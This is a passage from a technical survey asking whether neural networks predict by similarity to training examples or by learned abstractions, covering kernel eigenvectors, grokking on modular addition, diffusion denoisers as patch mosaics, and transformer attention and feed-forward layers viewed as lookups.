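Lin asked whether the final kernel also reveals which features a network uses. Each eigenvector of the kernel matrix assigns one number to every input in a dataset, so it can be compared with a known feature, such as whether the next word is a noun. The revised 2026 paper makes this comparison in three models.

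The first was a network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons that learned addition modulo 29. Its internal features are known to be sine and cosine waves of the two numbers and of their sum and difference. The kernel had two blocks of 56 large eigenvalues. The first block's eigenvectors scored 27.54 out of 28 for containing the waves of a single input number, and the second block's scored 26.53 for containing the waves of the sum. Random vectors scored about 1.8. The first block was there before training because the input encoding produces it. Only the second grew during training, and it grew fastest around the time the network began to generalize.

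The second model, a one-layer transformer trained on the same task, uses waves at only a few frequencies, which depend on the random initialization. Lin therefore tested whether the kernel picked out those particular frequencies. In the layers she examined, the leading eigenvectors matched the relevant waves with scores of 3.86 to 3.97 out of 4, while random vectors scored at most 0.16.

The third was Gemma-3-270M, a small pretrained language model. Lin took 1,024 passages of 64 tokens from a collection of simple stories and calculated 25 eigenvectors for each of the 18 layers. For each of 14 grammatical features, she chose the best-matching eigenvector on half of the passages and tested it on the rest. The score was the probability that a passage with the feature ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For nouns, the best eigenvector scored 0.994, compared with 0.964 for the best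 principal component of the model's activations. For plurals, the scores were 0.799 and 0.718. The eigenvectors scored higher on every feature except the third person. Lin stresses that these results are correlations. She did not change the model along an eigenvector to see whether its grammar changed, and principal components are a fairly weak baseline.

Alignment with the labels need not improve predictions either. Bhandarkar and Hanin studied deep linear networks in a feature-learning limit after a single gradient step. They looked at each layer's feature kernel, the dot product of its hidden representations, rather than the tangent kernel. If K is the matrix of dot products between inputs, layer ℓ's kernel becomes

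K + c·ℓ(ℓ + 1)(2ℓ + 1)·KyyᵀK,

where c depends on the step size and the number of examples. The added term points toward the labels and is 30 times larger in the fourth layer than in the first. Yet a kernel machine that fits the data exactly makes the same predictions with the new kernel as with the old one. With a penalty on large coefficients, which shrinks predictions toward zero, the new kernel only multiplies every prediction by the same constant. This can correct excessive shrinkage when the inputs vary strongly in a direction that matters for the label. When they vary equally in all directions, Bhandarkar and Hanin prove that it can't beat the original kernel with a well-chosen penalty.

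### Two readings of a learned distance

Domingos could cite the recursive feature machine as support. It keeps its training examples and predicts with a weighted sum of kernel values, where each example's coefficient is the same for every query. It beat neural networks on tabular data. On 12 tasks using photographs of faces, its most important direction had a correlation above 0.99 with that of a trained network's first layer. If feature learning amounts to learning a better distance, then networks still predict by similarity.

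But the model learns its distance from the labels, which a fixed kernel does not do. In the worked example, the labels raise the similarity between (1, 1) and (1, 3) from 0.67 to 0.99999. If the labels had equaled x₂, the same inputs would have moved apart relative to the others. As in the networks that Damian and colleagues studied, x₁ has become a simple abstraction, and the model compares inputs with stored examples afterwards. The second reading therefore seems to me to explain better why such a model needs fewer examples, while the first correctly describes how it turns the learned distance into an answer. The abstraction helps the model generalize far from its examples in the direction it has learned to disregard, as at (1, 3), but not in the direction that matters, as at (3, 1).

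A learned distance can also ignore the wrong features. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a recursive feature machine on photographs of airplanes and trucks in which the color of a small star in the corner indicated the class. Test accuracy rose from 55.8 to 100 percent as the distance came to depend on the star, but a rule based on the star would be useless on photographs without one.

A matrix can only stretch, shrink, combine or drop directions. If the label is x₁², the inputs 2 and −2 have the same label, but no M can bring them together without also bringing together every value in between. A hidden layer can avoid this by computing |x₁|. The same limit applies to recognizing "8" and "eight" as the same number, so evidence for abstractions of that kind has to come from a network's nonlinear layers.

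## Modular arithmetic, where the nearest examples give the wrong answer

In addition modulo 113, inputs with the same answer have nothing visible in common. Sums wrap around at 113, like hours on a clock, so 50 + 70 = 120 becomes 7. A developer trains a network on some of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs (a, b) and tests it on the rest. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, a list of 112 zeros and a single 1, so the input doesn't show that 50 comes just before 51.

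### Neighbors with the wrong sum

The closest inputs to a pair are those that share one of its numbers in the same position. For (50, 70), these are pairs such as (50, 71) and (12, 70). Changing one number always changes the sum, so all 224 of these neighbors have the wrong answer. The other 112 pairs that add up to 7, such as (3, 4), are as far from (50, 70) as possible. Nearest-neighbor voting on the raw symbols is therefore wrong for every held-out pair.

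In the full table, every wrong sum gets exactly two votes from the neighbors and the right sum gets none. A rule could choose the sum with no votes, but only if almost the whole table were stored. When 30 percent of the pairs are stored, an average of about 55 wrong sums also get no votes, compared with 0.3 when 95 percent are stored.

If each pair (a, b) is instead placed on a circle at the point (cos w(a + b), sin w(a + b)), with w = 2π/113, then (50, 70) and (3, 4) both land at 22.3 degrees, as does every other pair whose sum is 7 modulo 113. With 30 percent of the table stored, about 34 stored pairs share the held-out pair's point, and all of them have the right answer as their label. The voting rule is the same as before, but the features now encode the modular sum.

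### Generalization long after an exact fit

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on tables like this one and found that the networks could fit the training pairs long before they got the held-out pairs right. They called this delayed generalization grokking. In their most extreme example, a network learned division modulo 97 from half of the table. Its training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps, but its held-out accuracy barely moved for 100,000 steps and took almost a million to reach the same level.

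The delay depended strongly on the amount of data. When the training set held 25 to 30 percent of the entries in a table of permutations, removing another 1 percent of the data raised the median time to generalize by 40 to 50 percent. With larger training sets, the training and held-out curves stayed closer together. Weight decay more than halved the data needed to generalize, compared with most other changes to training. For some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks memorized the training examples but never generalized within the allotted time, even with 95 percent of the table.

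### The algorithm inside a trained transformer

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30 percent of the pairs modulo 113 and worked out how it added:

1. The embedding, the first layer's table of numbers for each symbol, converts a and b into sines and cosines at several frequencies, wₖ = 2πk/113.
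2. The middle layers multiply these waves to obtain cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa)cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa)sin(wₖb), and the corresponding sine.
3. For each possible answer c, the output layer computes cos(wₖ(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct sum.

This network used five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One frequency would be enough in principle, but the best wrong answer would then score 0.9985 against 1 for the correct one. Adding the five waves with equal weights gives the correct answer a score of 5 and the best wrong answer 2.59.

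Nanda and colleagues confirmed the algorithm by intervening in the network. The five waves need ten directions in the neurons' activity, a sine and a cosine for each wave. Keeping only these directions halved the loss, while removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers the same probability. This is stronger evidence than Lin's correlations between waves and the tangent kernel's eigenvectors, because it shows that the network depends on the waves.

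They then followed the waves through training with two measurements. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five waves remain in the output. Excluded loss is the training loss after removing those waves, and it stays low if the network has memorized its answers instead of using the waves.

| Passes through the data | Held-out loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
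| 1,400 to 9,400 | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

In the middle period, the network gradually switches from memorized answers to the waves, but its held-out loss does not improve. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), summarizing this work, explains that the memorized part still adds noise that hampers the general algorithm. Weight decay later removes that part, and test accuracy rises. Both measurements require knowing which frequencies the finished network uses. Nanda and colleagues say they could not have predicted when test accuracy would jump.

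### Why the general solution comes late

Nanda and colleagues attributed the delay to weight decay, and their networks did not generalize without some form of regularization. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) give a counterexample in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*. They trained a two-layer network on 90 percent of the pairs modulo 23 with plain gradient descent and no weight decay. The network still generalized late, and its weights grew during training.

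Their explanation is that the network starts close to the fixed-kernel regime. It first fits the training pairs with its initial tangent kernel, which is poorly suited to the task, and only later changes its features. A delay in generalization therefore requires a poor initial kernel and slow feature learning. It also requires an intermediate amount of data, because the network can't generalize with too little and generalizes immediately with too much.

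Kumar and colleagues tested this by changing the output scale, which Chizat and colleagues had used to force networks into the fixed-kernel regime. In the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied, a small scale eliminated the delay and a large one lengthened it. In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues kept random inputs fixed and used eigenvectors of the initial kernel as labels. The network generalized immediately with the top eigenvector, late with the 70th, and not at all with the 100th.

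Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, proved that such a transition can be sharp. Suppose the initial weights are α times a fixed set of weights and weight decay has strength λ. The decay shrinks the weights to about αe^(−λt) after training time t. While they are still large, a tiny change in their direction is enough to fit the labels, so the network acts as a kernel machine. This phase ends around

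t = (ln α)/λ.

With an initial weight scale of α = 100 and weight decay of λ = 0.0001, the early kernel phase lasts about 46,000 units of training time, and halving the weight decay doubles it. The theorem describes the limit of very large α and excludes ReLU networks. Lyu and colleagues did not prove it for modular addition, but their ReLU networks on that task showed the same pattern, with the jump in test accuracy coming later when the initial weights were larger or the decay was weaker. Without decay, the networks still generalized eventually, but less abruptly.

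Features learned later in training are not always better. Lyu and colleagues also constructed a problem in which the initial kernel gives the right answers and further training ruins them. They call this "misgrokking".

The role of weight size is still debated. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) reports that changing only the initial weight scale moves a network smoothly between delayed and ordinary generalization, but *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) calls the causal link between weight size and the delay unclear. Kumar and colleagues' explanation seems the best supported. They argue that large initial weights delay generalization because they keep the features nearly fixed, and that other ways of keeping the features nearly fixed have the same effect.

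### How much of the table each method needs

The kernel phase generalizes badly because a randomly initialized network treats all symbols alike. Its kernel would therefore have to learn every renamed version of the table equally well, and, as with parities, a fixed kernel cannot cover so many targets with few examples. *Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that unless such a kernel is trained on at least some constant fraction of all p² pairs, its average squared error is at least half that of always predicting zero.

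Networks that learn features can generalize from a fraction of the table that shrinks as p grows. Mohamadi and colleagues prove that about p^(5/3) pairs are enough, ignoring constants and logarithms, for two-layer networks that fit every training pair and give the correct answer nearly the largest possible lead for the size of their largest weight. That is about 2,640 pairs for p = 113, or a fifth of the table, and a tenth of the table for p near 1,000. The proof does not show that training finds such a network, although in their experiments gradient descent with a tiny penalty on the largest weight did generalize. They also found that the tangent kernel changed far more after the network had fitted its training data than before, as Kumar and colleagues' account predicts.

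The lower bound for kernels is on squared error, and a model can have a large squared error and still rank the correct sum first. Mohamadi and colleagues leave a bound on classification errors as an open problem. The lower bound also applies only to kernels chosen before seeing the data, because a kernel that is allowed to depend on the data can express any learning algorithm.

### Grokking without a neural network

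The lower bound doesn't cover recursive feature machines, the kernel machines that learn their distance measure from the data, and they also grok. In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues ran them on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 61. Each round solves a kernel problem exactly, so training loss was zero from the first round. Test accuracy stayed near zero for several rounds and then rose quickly to 100 percent. Delayed generalization therefore doesn't require gradient descent, weight decay or a falling training loss. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, also found it in Gaussian processes and linear regression.

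The learned distance changed steadily during the apparently idle rounds. For addition, the block of the matrix that links the first number to the second became circulant, with entries constant along diagonals that wrap around the edges. Sines and cosines are the natural coordinates of such a matrix, so the kernel comes to compare numbers by their sine and cosine components. The same pattern appeared in the first layer of neural networks trained on the task.

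When Mallinar and colleagues transformed the inputs with a random circulant matrix, an ordinary Gaussian kernel machine also generalized, without learning any features, and did better than the recursive feature machine. Neural networks trained on 17.5 percent of the table reached 100 percent test accuracy within several hundred passes on the transformed inputs, but did not reach it within 3,000 passes on the raw symbols.

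But the matrix alone can't perform the addition. A linear map that sends all pairs with the same sum to one point must send every pair to that point. Raising a by 1 would have to move the output by the same amount whatever a is, and after 113 steps a is back where it started, so that amount must be zero. The products of waves in step 2 of the network's algorithm therefore have to come from a nonlinear operation. In one version of the recursive feature machine, the kernel (xᵀMx')² produces them by squaring. Mallinar and colleagues prove that these kernel machines, given suitable circulant matrices and trained on the complete table, carry out the same wave algorithm for subtraction. It is still a conjecture that they also do so when trained on only part of the table.

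A recursive feature machine still compares examples after it groks, so grokking need not mark a switch from comparing examples to following a rule. Both the networks and the kernel machines generalize only after learning suitable features.

### From the toy task to language models

The details of the solution vary even within modular addition. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that fully connected networks use about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, while one-layer transformers use far fewer, and that changing the training settings can change the circuit. The paper proposes a single abstract algorithm behind these variants. The delay also depends on the task. In *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024), it weakened as the number of terms in the sum rose from two to five.

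Delayed generalization can occur on more natural data, but researchers have often had to induce it. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) did so on images, language and molecules, using a method that Lyu and colleagues describe as large initial weights with small weight decay. A textbook treatment, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), suggests that much longer training might bring a similar shift in language models as high-quality text runs out, but gives no experimental evidence. Pretraining usually makes only a few passes over most of its text, far fewer than the thousands made over the 3,831 pairs.

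There is better evidence that wave features also appear in language models. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) models their internal representation of a number a as a helix, which combines a straight line in a with waves of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The line suits ordinary addition, where sums don't wrap around, and the periods fit the decimal system, since 2, 5 and 10 all divide 100. The waves resemble the features that Nanda and colleagues found, but the result concerns fully trained models and does not show that they memorized sums first.

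Even on this toy task, the network can apply the learned rule only to numbers it saw in training. With 30 percent of the table, each number appears about 34 times in each position, which is enough for training to find its place on the circle. If a developer left out all 225 pairs that contain 50, the network would have no information about where 50 belongs, because its symbol is arbitrary. The task also has no noise, follows a single rule and is designed so that the nearest examples give the wrong answer. It shows that training can produce an abstraction where similarity between raw inputs fails, but not how often this happens in language models. In ordinary text, similar contexts often have similar continuations, so a model can predict a lot before it needs such a rule.

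## Image generators that assemble training patches

Diffusion models, the standard kind of image generator, learn to remove noise from pictures. For any finite training set, the best possible noise remover is a similarity-based predictor that averages the training images, weighting each by its likeness to the noisy picture. A model that learned this rule exactly could generate only copies of its training images. Real models often generate new images, so they must compute something else, but they could still be comparing the noisy picture with pieces of training images.

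### Removing noise in steps

A denoiser is a network trained to predict an original image from a noisy copy. Its input is z = x + σε, where x is a training image, ε is random noise added to every pixel and σ is the noise strength. The loss is the squared error between the network's prediction and x. The noise ranges from barely visible to strong enough to hide almost all of the image.

To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise. At each step the denoiser predicts a clean image D(z), and the program lowers the noise level from σ to σ′ by moving part of the way toward that prediction:

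z′ = D(z) + (σ′/σ)(z − D(z)).

Halving the noise level, for example, moves every pixel halfway to its predicted value. In this version of the procedure, the starting noise determines the final image, so researchers can give two models the same noise and compare their outputs pixel by pixel.

### The ideal denoiser

Several training images could have produced the same noisy picture z. The prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the average of these images, weighted by their probabilities. Every training image is equally likely in advance, and the chance that Gaussian noise turns xᵢ into z is proportional to exp(−‖z − xᵢ‖²/2σ²). The ideal denoiser is therefore

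D*(z) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, where wᵢ = exp(−‖z − xᵢ‖²/2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖z − xⱼ‖²/2σ²).

The weights here are a softmax of the scores, meaning that each score is exponentiated and divided by the sum of the exponentials. The formula is a Gaussian-kernel weighted average in which the training images serve as the labels and the noise level sets the kernel's width. A path-kernel sum can also describe a trained denoiser, but it compares gradients, whereas this formula compares the images directly.

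Suppose the training set has two images of one pixel each, black (−1) and white (1). The formula then simplifies to D*(z) = tanh(z/σ²). Starting at z = 0.5 and halving the noise level at every step gives:

| Noise level σ | Current pixel z | Ideal prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.84 |
| 0.25 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| 0.125 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

The pixel ends up exactly white. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) describe the process as positive feedback. The closer the picture comes to one training image, the more weight that image gets, which moves the picture closer still. As σ approaches zero, the nearest training image gets all the weight, and the denoiser becomes the nearest-neighbor rule.

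A diffusion model can therefore generate new images only by failing to minimize its training loss. In *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*, Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues (2024) measured this failure in four networks trained on CIFAR-10, at noise levels from 0.01 to 100. On noisy training images, the networks nearly matched the ideal denoiser when the noise was weak, because the original image was obvious. They also nearly matched it when the noise was very strong, because the best answer was close to the average of the dataset. They differed from it at noise levels between about 0.3 and 10. Their errors looked alike, even though the four architectures included transformers.

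The match at weak noise holds only near the training images. In *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) added a little noise to test images. The ideal denoiser replaced each test image with the nearest training image, while a trained network kept the test image's coarse structure. Inputs like these noisy test images almost never occur in training, so the loss does little to determine what a network does with them.

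### Matching patches instead of whole images

A convolutional network computes each output pixel from a limited window of the input and repeats the same computation at every position. Kamb and Ganguli derived the best denoiser that obeys both restrictions. It has the same form as the ideal denoiser, but it makes a separate comparison for every pixel:

1. Take the patch of the noisy image around the pixel.
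2. Compare it with every patch of the same size in the training images, wherever that patch lies.
3. Predict the average of those patches' center pixels, weighted by the same softmax of squared distances.

For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images of 32 × 32 pixels, this means comparing each patch with about 51 million others. Without the window, the denoiser can produce only shifted copies of whole training images. If it has the window but doesn't treat all positions equally, it can combine patches from different images but must keep each patch in its original position.

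Kamb and Ganguli proved that, if generation converges, every pixel of the finished image equals the center pixel of the training patch most similar to that pixel's surroundings. They call the result a patch mosaic. Their simplest example uses 3 × 3 pixel windows and two training images, one all black and one all white. The finished image can be any black and white pattern in which each pixel has the majority color of its window. Vertical stripes at least two pixels wide satisfy this rule. On a 32 × 32 grid whose edges wrap around, there are about 4.9 million such striped images.

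A model that looks up and combines training patches can therefore produce images that are not in the training data. This means a new image is not evidence that a model has learned an abstraction, such as a variable for the kind of object in the image.

The errors of real models also support this account. Image generators are known for drawing the wrong number of fingers or limbs, and the networks that Kamb and Ganguli trained on pictures of clothing drew trousers with three legs. The patch formula made the same mistakes when given the same starting noise. Late in generation, its windows are less than about five pixels wide, so part of the picture can become a leg regardless of how many legs there already are.

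### How well the formula predicts trained networks

Kamb and Ganguli's formula needs no training, but they tuned its window size at each noise level to match a trained network. They compared the formula's final images with the network's using r², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a prediction no better than a constant. For two convolutional architectures on four simple datasets, the median r² was between 0.89 and 0.96. One match, for a U-Net trained on faces, required the version of the formula in which patches keep their positions. A U-Net's window can cover the whole image, so its output can depend on each pixel's position, and in this dataset eyes and mouths always appear in similar places.

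The match is weaker for networks with attention, which is not confined to a local window. For a pretrained U-Net with attention layers on CIFAR-10, the median r² fell to 0.77, still above the ideal denoiser's 0.48. Many outputs looked as if the network had cut a coherent object out of the predicted mosaic and smoothed the background behind it. The formula has no step for this, and Kamb and Ganguli leave the role of attention to future work.

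Niedoba and colleagues built a similar formula, which denoises patches separately and averages them where they overlap. They also measured how much each output pixel depends on each input pixel. Half of the total sensitivity fell within a 3 × 3 window at a noise level of 0.03 and within a 13 × 13 window at a noise level of 30.

### Where the windows come from

Transformers have no built-in preference for small windows, yet they depend on similar ones. Lukoianov and colleagues concluded that the windows come from the statistics of the images. Suppose two neighboring pixels each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. If the noise also has variance 1, the best linear estimate of the first pixel weights that pixel's noisy value by 0.37 and its neighbor's by 0.28. If the noise variance is 0.01, the weights are 0.95 and 0.04. The window shrinks as the noise falls because a nearly clean pixel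 makes its neighbors redundant.

The general form of this estimate is the Wiener filter. It splits an image into the dataset's principal components, the patterns along which the images vary most, and multiplies each by v/(v + σ²), where v is the variance of that component. On CIFAR-10, a U-Net and a transformer both had windows much like the filter's. On centered faces, the windows spread to related features, such as the other eye. When Lukoianov and colleagues added a faint W in a random color to every CIFAR-10 image and trained a U-Net on the results, its window took the shape of a W at low noise levels.

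They then compared several formulas with one trained U-Net. Their network and test procedure differed from Kamb and Ganguli's. The table gives the average r².

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Faces | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal denoiser | −0.55 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Kamb and Ganguli's patches | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Niedoba and colleagues' patches | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Wiener filter | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
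| Patches with windows from the Wiener filter | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Same network, different random start | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The Wiener filter beat Kamb and Ganguli's formula on all three datasets, although it uses only the mean and covariance of the images, not patches. So a good match between a patch formula and a network does not prove that the network works by matching patches. Much also remains unexplained, as the last row shows, especially on MNIST, where a second network agreed almost perfectly with the first but no formula reached 0.5.

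### Two networks trained on separate faces

Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, tested whether generated images depend on particular training examples. They divided face photographs into two sets with no images in common, trained a U-Net on each, and started both networks from the same noise. With up to 100 training images, each network reproduced pictures from its own set. With 1,000, the outputs resembled training images but were distorted. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly identical faces, which did not resemble the images in either set.

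The networks had stopped copying individual photographs, but they may not have learned anything as abstract as a face. Two large random sets of faces have almost the same mean and covariance, so Wiener filters fitted to them would also agree. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (2026) develops this argument in detail with a linear model. Patch lookup could also give similar results for both sets if each contained close matches for most patches. In *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024), removing the training images that most resembled a generated digit made no visible difference to it when the training set had 8,192 digits. This result is also compatible with patch lookup if the remaining images contain similar strokes.

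Kadkhodaie and colleagues propose a more specific account of what the networks learn. For a given noisy image, they calculated which patterns the denoiser kept and which it removed. It kept waves that followed the image's contours and filled its smooth regions. They call these patterns geometry-adaptive harmonic bases. The patterns change from image to image, unlike the components of a Wiener filter.

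On artificial images with smooth regions and smooth contours, for which such patterns are in theory close to optimal, the networks performed almost as well as possible. Another test used pictures of a single disk. Five numbers describe each picture completely: two for the disk's position, one for its size, and two for the brightness of the disk and background. An ideal denoiser would keep only the five patterns that correspond to these numbers. The network found all five but also kept unnecessary waves, and it kept more of them as the noise decreased. It had learned the variables that generate the images, which is some evidence of abstraction, but it did not rely only on them.

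In a third test, the researchers applied the same pixel shuffle to every face, and the network performed much worse. This is hard to explain by data statistics alone, because shuffling only reorders the entries of the covariance matrix, and a Wiener filter would do equally well on the shuffled faces. The architecture must therefore affect which statistics a network can learn easily. *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026), which compares different denoisers trained on the same 1,000 faces, also concludes that neither dataset statistics nor locality alone explains new images. The wave patterns may be specific to convolutional networks, since *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) reports that transformers do not appear to favor them.

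### When copying begins

A network large enough to learn the ideal denoiser may still generate new images if training stops early enough. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained U-Nets on sets of 128 to 32,768 small grayscale faces. They counted a generated image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

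Image quality stopped improving after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copying began after about 300 steps per training image, or about 307,000 steps for 1,024 images and 1.2 million for 4,096. By these figures, a network trained on fewer than about 330 images would start copying before it could generate good ones. Doubling the network's width roughly halved the number of steps needed for both.

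Bonnaire and colleagues found that copying still began at a time proportional to the number of training images when they used the whole training set at every step. Each image was then seen once per step regardless of the set's size, so the delay does not arise merely because images in a larger set come up less often. Their explanation is that networks learn smooth functions first. At low noise, the ideal denoiser changes abruptly between one training image and the next, and a network needs a long time to fit those jumps.

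They derived the same two phases for a denoiser with a random, fixed first layer, which is a kernel machine. Its kernel has some large eigenvalues that do not depend on the number of examples, and training fits the corresponding directions quickly. Memorizing individual examples depends on much smaller eigenvalues. The delay before copying therefore does not require learned features. The order is the reverse of grokking, where memorizing comes first. For photographs, the smooth early solution is already a good denoiser, whereas it is useless for modular addition.

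The experiments used networks with 1 to 16 million weights and mostly plain gradient descent with momentum. With Adam, the more common optimizer, both phases still appeared on artificial data, but after far fewer steps. *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) found a similar pattern in transformers, for both diffusion and next-token prediction. The time until memorization grew roughly in proportion to the number of examples (with an exponent of 1.0 to 1.1). The smallest diffusion model took longer to memorize than a comparable next-token model, and a larger next-token model memorized sooner.

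These measurements can't show whether a network uses an abstraction before it starts copying, because the copying test compares whole images. The test would usually count a mosaic as new even if every pixel came from a training patch.

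## Lookup operations inside a transformer

The softmax average that defines the ideal denoiser is also a basic operation of the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. A transformer represents each token of a text as a vector, or list of numbers, and updates these vectors layer by layer. In each layer, attention heads move information between tokens, and a feed-forward layer then processes each token separately. Researchers have described both parts as lookups, with attention retrieving information from the tokens of the current prompt and the feed-forward layer retrieving it from its own weights.

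### Attention as a weighted average over the prompt

An attention head computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. To update a token, it compares that token's query q with the keys k₁, …, kₙ of the tokens it can see and averages their values:

output = w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ, where wᵢ = exp(βq·kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βq·kⱼ).

The factor β is normally 1/√d for keys with d entries. Suppose a prompt has three tokens with keys (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1) and values 10, 20 and 60. If the query is (2, 0), its dot products with the keys are 2, 1.6 and 0.

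| β | Weights of the three tokens | Output | Tokens needed for 90% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.36, 0.35, 0.29 | 28.2 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.55, 0.37, 0.07 | 17.5 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.98, 0.02, 0.00 | 10.2 | 1 |

A small β gives nearly the plain average of the values, 30, and a large β nearly returns the value of the best match.

*Transformer Dissection* (Tsai, Bai and colleagues, 2019) identifies this operation as kernel smoothing, the statistical name for a kernel-weighted average. *DiScoFormer* (2025) proves that the weights are exactly those of a Gaussian kernel if all keys have the same length, as they do here. If the lengths differ, longer keys receive extra weight. The score is not strictly a kernel, because queries and keys come from different weight matrices, which makes it asymmetric. Tsai and colleagues found that symmetric versions performed about as well on translation and text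 prediction. Training shapes both matrices, so the head uses a learned similarity, much like the learned distance in a recursive feature machine.

The three stored items in the example are in the prompt, not in the training set. The training data affect the result only through the weights that produce the query, key and value vectors. A head can therefore be a kernel smoother whether or not the model's answer depends on resemblance to particular training examples.

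Attention is also closely related to associative memories, which return a stored pattern when given a damaged or partial version of it. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (Ramsauer, Schäfl et al., 2020) introduces a new version of the Hopfield network, a classic associative memory. One retrieval step in this network is the same as attention, apart from a matrix that converts the retrieved pattern into a value. The step nearly recovers a stored pattern that is well separated from the others, but when several patterns are alike, it returns an average of them.

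Ramsauer and colleagues also counted how many tokens it took to reach 90 percent of the attention weight in each head of BERT, an early transformer. Many heads in the lower layers typically needed more than half of the tokens, so they averaged over the text instead of picking out one item. Heads that needed at most 1/32 of the tokens were common in the middle layers.

### Trained layers as attention over past training inputs

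There is also an exact way to bring the training data into the picture. Queries, keys and values come from linear layers, which multiply a vector by a weight matrix W. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, rewrite the output of any linear layer trained by gradient descent as

Wx = W₀x + Σₜ eₜ(xₜ·x).

Here W₀ is the initial matrix, xₜ is the t-th input the layer received during training, and eₜ is the correction training made in response. This is attention without the softmax, with past inputs as keys and corrections as values. The expression applies the kernel form of a linear model to each layer separately, so it avoids the approximation in Domingos's formula for the whole network.

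Irie and colleagues recorded the 384,000 inputs that each layer of a small MNIST classifier received during training. For each test digit, they added up the attention weights by class. When the classifier was right, the class with the largest total matched its answer 75.1 percent of the time at the input layer and 84.7 percent at the last layer. When it was wrong, the match rate at the last layer was only 60.1 percent. These totals leave out the corrections eₜ, so they do not fully determine the output.

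In another experiment, the researchers trained a network on digits and then on pictures of clothing. Its accuracy on digits fell from 97 to 45 percent, although every digit's term was still in the sum. Removing the clothing terms from every layer would restore the earlier network exactly. Accuracy fell because the new terms interfered with the old ones. For example, the network classified one handwritten 1 as a 3 while giving high weight to pictures of dresses, which had the same label as the digit 3.

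A small recurrent language model gave similar results with text. For the words "Her principal" in an article about a warship, the training passages with the highest weights also described warships' equipment. A similarly structured sentence about the singer Nina Simone was not among them. The method requires storing every layer's training inputs, so Irie and colleagues could not apply it to large models or models that were already trained. Like Domingos's theorem, it cannot distinguish memorization from abstraction.

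### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

Leaving out constant terms, a feed-forward layer computes

FF(x) = Σᵢ ReLU(x·kᵢ)vᵢ.

Each hidden neuron has a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, both learned weights that stay the same for every prompt. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the key detects a pattern in the text and the value stores a prediction of what comes next.

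They tested this on a 16-layer language model with 65,536 such neurons. For each of 160 randomly chosen keys, graduate students examined the 25 training passages that activated it most. The students found at least one pattern for every key and 3.6 on average. Patterns in the lower layers often depended on a particular last word, such as "substitutes", while those in the upper layers more often depended on meaning, as with passages about television shows.

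The evidence about values is weaker. Geva and colleagues converted each value into a ranking of possible next tokens and compared the top token with the one that followed the passage that most activated the corresponding key. The two tokens almost never matched in the first ten layers, and the match rate reached only 3.5 percent in the upper layers. That is far above the 0.0004 percent expected by chance, but most values still have no clear link to the text that follows their keys' patterns.

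The same experiments provide evidence against the idea that each fact sits in one neuron. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 percent of a layer's 4,096 neurons. In at least 68 percent of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from that of every neuron in it. For example, if one neuron adds 3, 2 and 0 to the scores of "red", "blue" and "green", and another adds 0, 2 and 3, "blue" gains the most overall although neither neuron ranks it first. When a neuron's top prediction did match the layer's, the predicted token was a common word such as "the" or "of" in 60 percent of cases.

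A matrix can hold a complete lookup table without giving any entry its own neuron. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) describes a matrix that stores the probability of every token following every other token. The matrix is a sum with one term for each pair of tokens, so each entry is spread across many weights. Multiplying the matrix by a token's vector retrieves that token's row of the table if different tokens have nearly perpendicular vectors.

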